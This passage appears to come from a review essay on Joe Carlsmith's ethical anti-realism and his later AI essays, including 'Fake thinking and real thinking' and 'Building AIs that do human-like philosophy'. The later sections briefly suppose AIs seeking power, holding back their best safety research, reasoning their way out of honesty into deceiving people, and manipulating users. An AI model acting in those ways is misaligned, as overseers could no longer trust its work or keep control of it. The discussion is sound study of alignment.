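The diner now decides what "will have been true" of them all along, but this doesn't change the past. Carlsmith relies on compatibilism about free will, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier causes determine what they do. Even if an observer knew enough yesterday to predict that the diner would put down the pork chop, the diner still has to make the decision. The prediction was correct because the diner was going to think about the pig and decide that way. If they had been going to decide otherwise, the observer would have predicted something else. Carlsmith adds in a note that if someone told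 the diner the prediction, the diner could choose to make the thought experiment incoherent, presumably by doing the opposite.

Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out freedom, can reply that the diner only discovers what they were always going to do. Carlsmith says they are wrong and that this matters, but he doesn't argue the point in this essay. If they are right, the diner's choice might reveal their values without settling anything. Carlsmith counts both the choice and its causes as part of what a person values, so on his view the choice partly reveals the diner's values and partly settles them.

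Carlsmith thinks this also explains why realists dislike hearing moral claims translated into talk of "what I care about". The phrase makes people look at themselves as a psychologist might, when they are trying to decide about the pig. Anti-realists have the opposite weakness, and many of them hope that if they knew enough science, including science about themselves, they would never have to choose.

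### The self you would become

Another anti-realist might tell the diner to find out what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought about them for long enough. On this view, which Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, they would value it under these improved conditions. This explains how people can be wrong about what to value even if there are no moral facts. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot, and Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew.

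Idealizing subjectivism had been something like Carlsmith's best guess, but in the 2021 essay he doubts that idealized values can have the authority people want to give them. Human values are tangled, and different ways of improving a person may lead to different results, perhaps depending on which books they read first. He imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants a world full of tiny mirrored machines running a computation that the present Carlsmith can't understand. This being tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake.

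Carlsmith can't tell whether the being is wiser than he is or has just become alien to him. To tell, he would first need to know which process of improvement to trust. His present preferences about which process to trust conflict with each other and may be mistaken. Asking what an improved Carlsmith would trust is circular, like using the best voting procedure to find out which voting procedure is best.

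Even a fully informed person would still have to decide what to do. Suppose the diner with the pork chop is fully informed and believes they should do whatever a fully informed version of themselves would do. They already are that version, so they ask what they would do, and the answer is whatever they should do, which is circular and leaves the decision unmade. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

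Carlsmith still thinks imagined selves make good advisers. One he consults is a ghost who can go anywhere in space and time and see what his actions mean for other people. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

Carlsmith describes the result as closer to existentialism than people who hold this kind of view usually admit. That puts him at odds with Murdoch, who developed her account of attention partly in opposition to Jean-Paul Sartre's existentialism, in which the will freely chooses its own values. She thought that people can choose only within the world they can see, and that someone who sees a situation properly often has little left to decide. Murdoch's account may be enough for a diner whose heart warms to the pig, but a diner whose heart stays cold after looking still has to choose, and on that point Carlsmith is closer to Sartre.

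### Guilt, conformity and cruelty

The diner might put down the pork chop only because the friend is watching. Carlsmith's wording excludes this case, since he requires that the pig's suffering move them. The act by itself doesn't show what the diner values, and what they eat alone the next week would be better evidence. The diner can also be wrong about why they put the chop down. Betty, another of Carlsmith's examples from 2021, feels passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Guilt is harder to classify, because feeling guilty about the pig may be a way of responding to its suffering, while feeling guilty about looking like a hypocrite is not.

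A single lapse doesn't prove much either. Someone who finishes the pork chop and feels ashamed may care about pigs but be weak-willed. Carlsmith thinks this excuse has limits, though. If someone says they love eating bricks but never eats one, weakness of will can't explain why.

The argument doesn't settle which choice the diner should make. If they stop eating for the pig's sake, it will have been true that they cared about it, and if they finish the meal untroubled, that they didn't, or not enough. Carlsmith asks only what they see when they look out of their own eyes. In 2021, he wrote that choices of this kind are in a sense infallible, because the person is creating a standard rather than trying to meet one. He conceded that he had no worked-out account of how such choices could avoid being arbitrary. He expected them to differ from picking between two identical things because the person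 choosing isn't indifferent, though that may also be true of the man who beats his dog.

Suppose that this man sees himself whole. He has watched the dog closely, knows that it suffers, knows where his tastes came from, and approves of them. Julius King, in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat* (1970), is a little like this man. He is very perceptive about other people's weaknesses and uses what he notices to harm them. Murdoch can say that Julius fails morally because his attention, though accurate, is neither just nor loving. Carlsmith can say that too, but only by standards that Julius doesn't share. In 2021, Carlsmith granted that idealizing subjectivists must accept that a coherent agent can sometimes pursue something appalling without making a mistake by its own standards.

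*Seeing more whole* comes closest to giving an account of error in a short example. Carlsmith asks himself whether to stab a pencil into his own eye, answers "No", and expects this to make sense whether or not there are moral facts. Stabbing his eye would be a mistake because he cares about it. The man with the dog asks himself whether to beat it and answers "Yes". An anti-realist can condemn him and take the dog away for the dog's sake, but needs more than Carlsmith provides to show that the man is mistaken. Carlsmith set aside the question of moral error at the start, and this leaves a serious gap, because cruelty is the case in which people most want to say that someone has got ethics wrong.

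### Poise

Carlsmith says there are limits to what choosing can do. People can't gain the ability to fly by believing hard enough that they can, and they can't come to care about distant strangers by saying they do and then behaving as before. He also warns that bad philosophy is still harmful, and often more so when people pursue it with enthusiasm and confidence.

Self-examination isn't a supreme value either, and it competes for time with things like jogging. Carlsmith had asked how much tidy values or protection from money pumps are worth, and he admits that the same question applies to self-examination. He says it is worth a lot to him.

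Carlsmith ends the essay by describing someone who knows what they are doing and why, and who has chosen it. He calls this poise, then perhaps grace, and then "a kind of adulthood". He doesn't claim that he or anyone else has reached it. He writes that in many ways people are still children, who barely have eyes and never see anything close to whole, but that they can try to look steadily.

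## Carlsmith's later essays on thinking well and on AI

Carlsmith says little about the future in his 2023 essays, except that *Seeing more whole* warns against dismissing arguments about future people by appealing to a policy nobody can have. This warning doesn't imply that future people matter as much as present ones. Someone can still resist some of the arguments by knowingly giving up Benign Addition, which is a position people can actually hold.

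In a note to the same essay, Carlsmith writes that phrases like "future people" and "children far away" seem abstract but are ways of talking about many concrete things at once. He returned to this idea in 2025.

### Will AIs make themselves coherent?

The companion essay, *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, does mention AI, in a long footnote about a prediction that Carlsmith associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. The prediction is roughly that powerful AIs will end up with consistent goals, because a system with circular preferences wastes resources, and that they will seek power to achieve those goals. Carlsmith separates this prediction from his own question, which is whether people should make themselves coherent. Someone could expect coherent machines to take over the future and still see no reason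 to become coherent.

But the prediction depends partly on his answer. An AI might become coherent because it changes itself, or because something outside changes it, such as training or commercial pressure. People who expect an AI to change itself usually assume that coherence is "free power", which any system would want. But if a person with circular preferences has to give up something they care about to become coherent, the same may be true of an AI, which would then have less reason to change itself. Carlsmith says the argument from outside pressure also weakens, to the extent that it relies on free power.

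That last point is less convincing. The loss Carlsmith describes falls on whoever has the preferences. If a company trains an AI to trade profitably and the training removes one of the AI's circular preferences, the company loses nothing it cares about and keeps the extra dollar. Carlsmith guesses that the strongest arguments for expecting coherent AIs concern outside pressure. He also warns that it isn't always clear what the prediction rules out, because any pattern of behaviour maximizes some utility function.

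### Attunement

A year later, in *On attunement* (March 2024), Carlsmith wrote at more length about the receptive attention he had called looking again. The essay belongs to his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He begins by sorting human motives by the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering. White is morality, blue knowledge, black power and red passion. Green is harder to name, but he associates it with wisdom, humility and respect for nature. He then quotes his companion essay, where he wrote that anti-realist rationality "will roar into life" when given a goal but gets confused when asked which goals to have. On the usual anti-realist picture, passion sets the goals, and people want power to achieve them and knowledge to get power. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out how people find out what matters to them.

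He calls the missing part attunement, "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". One of his examples comes from the novelist Zadie Smith, who for years heard Joni Mitchell's singing as noise. That changed on a visit to Tintern Abbey, and now the songs make her cry. Carlsmith observes that experiences like this often involve no new facts. Hunger, lust, pride and fear can be more intense than attunement and are much more common, but he trusts attunement far more when he decides how to live.

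Carlsmith refers back to his earlier writing several times, repeating that this kind of attention pulls him towards realism and reusing the phrases "living from the inside" and "looking out of your own eyes" from *Seeing more whole*. But he now relies on this attention more. In 2023, looking again was one thing the diner could do before deciding about the pork chop. In 2024, Carlsmith says that experiences of attunement are at the core of how he learns about morality, and that he is more committed to them than to any theory of what grounds them. He allows that this may just be because he trusts some experiences of caring more than others, and he doubts that everyone is like him.

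This is in tension with his complaint about the friend whose values were "a big mess". That friend couldn't say what he was fighting for, and a critic could say the same of someone who follows attunement without knowing what it reveals. Carlsmith answers that people can't wait for the theory. He points out that they could speak before anyone had a theory of how words refer to things, and that they can love things their theory of their own hearts leaves out. That is a good reason to act before the theory is finished, but attuned people still can't tell anyone in advance what they will do.

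Another friend, a moral realist, worries that AI researchers see every agent as a machine pursuing arbitrary preferences, and will build AIs that ask what they want but never what is good. Carlsmith finds the friend too confident about realism but thinks anti-realists can share the fear. If attunement is part of how people know what they love, then a future without it has lost something by their own standards, whether or not there are moral facts. He hopes civilization will keep adjusting gradually, as a plant grows towards the light, rather than have a few powerful people work out the right values and then put them into practice.

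### Real and fake thinking

In *Fake thinking and real thinking*, Carlsmith (2025) gives his fullest account of a matching standard for beliefs. His own thinking about AI risk sometimes seems fake to him, and he identifies five differences between fake and real thinking that tend to go together.

| Contrast | Fake thinking about AI | Real thinking about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Map and world | Moving concepts like "AGI" and "doom" around | Trying to see the actual future behind them |
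| Hollow and solid | Using the term "AI takeover" while finding it a bit silly | Using terms he can tie to something real, like the Claude he talks to on his phone |
| Rote and new | Rehearsing what he or others have already said | Learning something |
| Soldier and scout | Defending the view that AI risk is serious | Finding out whether it is |
| Dry and visceral | Feeling nothing, though everything he cares about may be at stake | Feeling what is at stake |

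Carlsmith thinks "fake" is a little too mean, since people who think this way needn't be pretending. He also doesn't recommend real thinking for everything. It takes more effort, and people rarely need it to decide whether to bring a jacket. It becomes more valuable as the stakes and difficulty increase.

Carlsmith argues that real thinking is better at getting to the truth. Suppose you were building an engine that makes accurate maps for a living creature. It would have to collect new data, use concepts that match real things, keep improving its map, avoid defending any particular map, and work hardest on what the creature cares about. Those are the five features of real thinking. Carlsmith doesn't claim that evolution built exactly this engine. Minds also have to manage a person's social life and sense of self, and he suspects that some thinking seems fake because people use it for those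 purposes while telling themselves they want the truth.

Some of his techniques resemble looking again. In 2021, while he was writing a report on power-seeking AI, a concept close to "intelligence" began to seem abstract and fake to him. He walked up Twin Peaks in San Francisco, looked out over the city at night, and thought that something about humans had built all this. When he wonders whether AIs could automate research on AI safety, he pictures people he knows at Anthropic trying to do it with a version of Claude. In some scenarios, they can't tell whether Claude's research is any good, or they think it's going well but are missing mistakes. In others, Claude is deliberately holding back its best work, or the research really is going well. He then imagines having loudly predicted success or failure and turning out to be wrong.

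Carlsmith ties real thinking to attunement, but its connection with *Seeing more whole* is mostly a resemblance. He recalls that he used to talk about ethics like a realist while suspecting that the game was somehow empty. He also describes real thinking as a way to be more of an adult, which recalls the "kind of adulthood" at the end of the 2023 essay. An important difference between the two standards is that the diner partly settles what they value by choosing, whereas choosing can't settle whether the campsite is over the next hill. Carlsmith finds it relaxing to remember that he is helpless about the truth. He is a bit wary of people who want to "figure out what they believe" about AI, because that sounds like a project of self-discovery or self-creation, when they mainly need to look at the world.

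Some readers tried to simplify the distinction. In *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, johnswentworth (2025) proposed that fake thoughts represent things in other worlds and real thoughts represent things in the physical one. A commenter, peterbarnett, wasn't convinced, and the proposal does seem to miss something, since people can think in a rote or defensive way about their own bank balance. One reader of *Fake thinking and real thinking* on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, suggested that fake thinkers apply rules to strings of words, while real thinkers build a model of what the words mean. Carlsmith replied that this was one aspect of the distinction. Another reader didn't recognize the experience Carlsmith described, and said they could always tell whether they were becoming less confused.

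Carlsmith bases his claim that the five features go together mostly on how his own thinking feels to him. I expect the visceral feature to occur without the others fairly often, because people also defend a position hardest when they feel strongly about it.

### Philosophy for unfamiliar cases

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith discusses philosophical questions that AIs will face and that humans can't answer for them. The essay is the ninth in his series on the alignment problem, which is how to build AIs that behave as people want them to. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, and the company's communications staff did not review it.

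Carlsmith starts from the same practice as in *Seeing more whole*, adjusting principles and judgments until they fit, though he doesn't mention that essay. For example, a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief, then tests the definition on an odd case, such as someone who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock. In 2023, Carlsmith asked why anti-realists should bother with this practice. Here he describes one use for it, which is extending concepts to situations nobody has met before. Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding problem out-of-distribution generalization, where a system has to handle inputs unlike the ones it learned from. An AI that tries to be honest will have to apply the concept of honesty to decisions no human has ever made, because it will know more and be able to do more than any human.

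Carlsmith's main example is whether using pigs for medical experiments is acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question. People with different values will answer it differently, and even people who start from the same values may refine them differently. They can still want an AI to extend their concepts in their own way, because it is theirs, even if they can't describe it. He therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of "good" or "correct" philosophy. He thinks teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than like teaching science or mathematics, where all rational beings might reach similar methods.

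The pig example partly resembles the one about the diner and the pork chop. The diner could look again, choose, and so partly settle what they cared about. An AI that decides the question about experiments may also partly settle what it values, but not what anyone else values. Carlsmith therefore needs a standard outside the AI's choice, and he uses the philosophy that humans "would endorse on reflection". That is close to the appeal to idealized values that he criticized in 2021, when he pointed out that different ways of reflecting could lead the same person to different conclusions. He concedes that different humans may endorse different kinds of philosophy even on reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do to the question of whom it should be aligned with, and doesn't try to answer either, except to assume that the answer is some human or group of humans.

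### Being able to do it and actually doing it

Carlsmith distinguishes being good at human-like philosophy (capability) from actually doing philosophy that way (disposition). He expects advanced AIs to get the capability eventually. For example, a superintelligent AI would know better than we do how we would extend our concept of manipulation, but it might not care. The timing still matters because people will want help from earlier systems.

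The right disposition may be harder to give an AI in philosophy than in other fields. If a question has an objective answer, an AI may pick up good ways of answering it from its other training, but a way of reasoning peculiar to humans is less likely to emerge by default. People also have less to check philosophical work against. They can score old forecasts, and test arguments that an AI is safe on low-stakes uses before relying on them for dangerous ones. In ethics, they can find out what people came to agree on, but not whether the agreement was right.

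Carlsmith proposes training AIs on examples of excellent human philosophy, preferably by people facing a real decision, since academic papers mostly contain more theoretical arguments. Researchers would also use AIs to help them judge reasoning they couldn't judge alone, an approach called scalable oversight. They could let AIs reflect on their own principles, and perhaps modify themselves in a safely contained setting, and observe the results. He also wants tools for inspecting the AIs' reasoning, so that people don't have to rely only on its conclusions.

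### How much has to go right

Carlsmith doesn't think humans must solve philosophy before they can build safe AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and he rejects the project of building one we could trust to run the universe. It takes no sophisticated philosophy to see that killing everyone, escaping human control and lying about one's motives are unwanted. When a case is less clear, an AI can often just ask.

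Yudkowsky has argued that people couldn't build even an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible, because it would seek out borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and we don't. Carlsmith answers that a concept only has to hold up under the amount of optimization an AI actually applies to it. An AI can be honest without trying to be as honest as possible, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest when it matters. Borderline cases also tend to be less important. For example, someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive.

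He also mentions a danger in the other direction, that an AI might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that the value is misguided or outweighed, and begin deceiving people. This is what Scott Alexander feared from philosophers with proofs, except that here the AI would accept the proof and other people would face the consequences.

Manipulation is the case that worries Carlsmith most. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much harder to say when emotional rhetoric is. He expects advanced AIs to become far better at predicting and steering people than parents are with their children or advertisers with their customers. They would then face hard cases all the time, and he thinks getting them systematically wrong could lead to an existential catastrophe. Often they couldn't ask for guidance, because the situation would be too complicated to explain or there wouldn't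 be time. Even when they could ask what counts as manipulation, an AI might know that people's answer will depend on how it words the question, so it would already have to decide what counts as manipulation in order to choose the wording.

Judging an AI by what people would endorse runs into the same difficulty. The readers of Carlsmith's imaginary novel approved of the egoists they had become, and people whom an AI had skilfully manipulated might also approve of having been manipulated. Their approval doesn't show that the AI behaved well unless they reflected without its interference, and someone has to define what counts as interference.

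Carlsmith would postpone many other questions, such as how to govern space settlement, until safe AIs can help with them, but not this one, because those AIs may already be able to manipulate the people they are helping.

### Objections

The most detailed reply to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* on LessWrong came from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography who has long written about AI safety and the nature of philosophy. Dai thinks that Carlsmith understates the difficulties. He argues that human feedback on philosophy is slow, expensive and without a trustworthy basis. Human judges may also fail when a superhuman system is optimizing for their approval, and Dai finds the published results on scalable oversight underwhelming. An AI could look philosophically competent and still lack important parts of human philosophy. If AIs overtook humans at most other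 things before philosophy, it might be too late to stop. Dai later added that the AIs themselves might provide a way out by realizing that they are bad at philosophy and seeing why that calls for a pause. In an interview with Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, Dai also discussed whether the wisdom of AIs must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

Dai's remaining objection is that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much. The builders of an AI would have to either impose their own tradition on others or reproduce all the traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable. An anti-realist can deny that disagreement proves anyone wrong, but the builders would still have to choose, and Carlsmith's comparison with "aligned to whom?" doesn't resolve that choice. Another commenter mentioned the Aztecs, whose worldview was also human. Carlsmith can answer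 that he means philosophy people would endorse on reflection, but he would then have to say which people.

Another reader warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, and recommended critics of the method, including Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan. If these critics are right, an AI that copied what most philosophers do would copy a mistake. The reader acknowledged that Carlsmith says only that philosophers "typically" work this way. Someone else found the essay's tone unsteady. They thought a world in which AIs constantly face the manipulation problem sounded "absurdly dangerous", and asked whether Carlsmith thinks a pause would be ideal but impossible. The question is reasonable, because he argues for doing this philosophy well but doesn't say in the essay whether anyone should build such AIs yet.

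*Can AI do philosophy?*, which Forethought published in 2026, favours relying on AIs whose reasoning methods have proved accurate in fields where people can check the answers. It concedes that good reasoning may work differently where nobody can check, but maintains that this approach gets people about as close to the right answers as they can get. One reader objected that people can also ask whether an AI's philosophical principles are plausible in themselves. The reply was that the plan should probably also test AIs on philosophical questions whose answers we are already confident of. The reader thought this still left open how to decide which answers to mark as right.

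The plan only partly fits Carlsmith's problem. He suspects that a lot of philosophy is just clear reasoning plus habits that work in other fields, and an AI could show that it has those by doing well in physics. But if no fact settles whether we may experiment on pigs, success in physics is weak evidence that an AI will extend our concepts as we would. Another of Forethought's readers thinks ethics is empirical, and compares it to our confidence that stars go on existing beyond the edge of the observable universe. We believe that because people have tested the underlying physical theory in many other places. It is hard to say how we could similarly test a theory about whether we may experiment on pigs.
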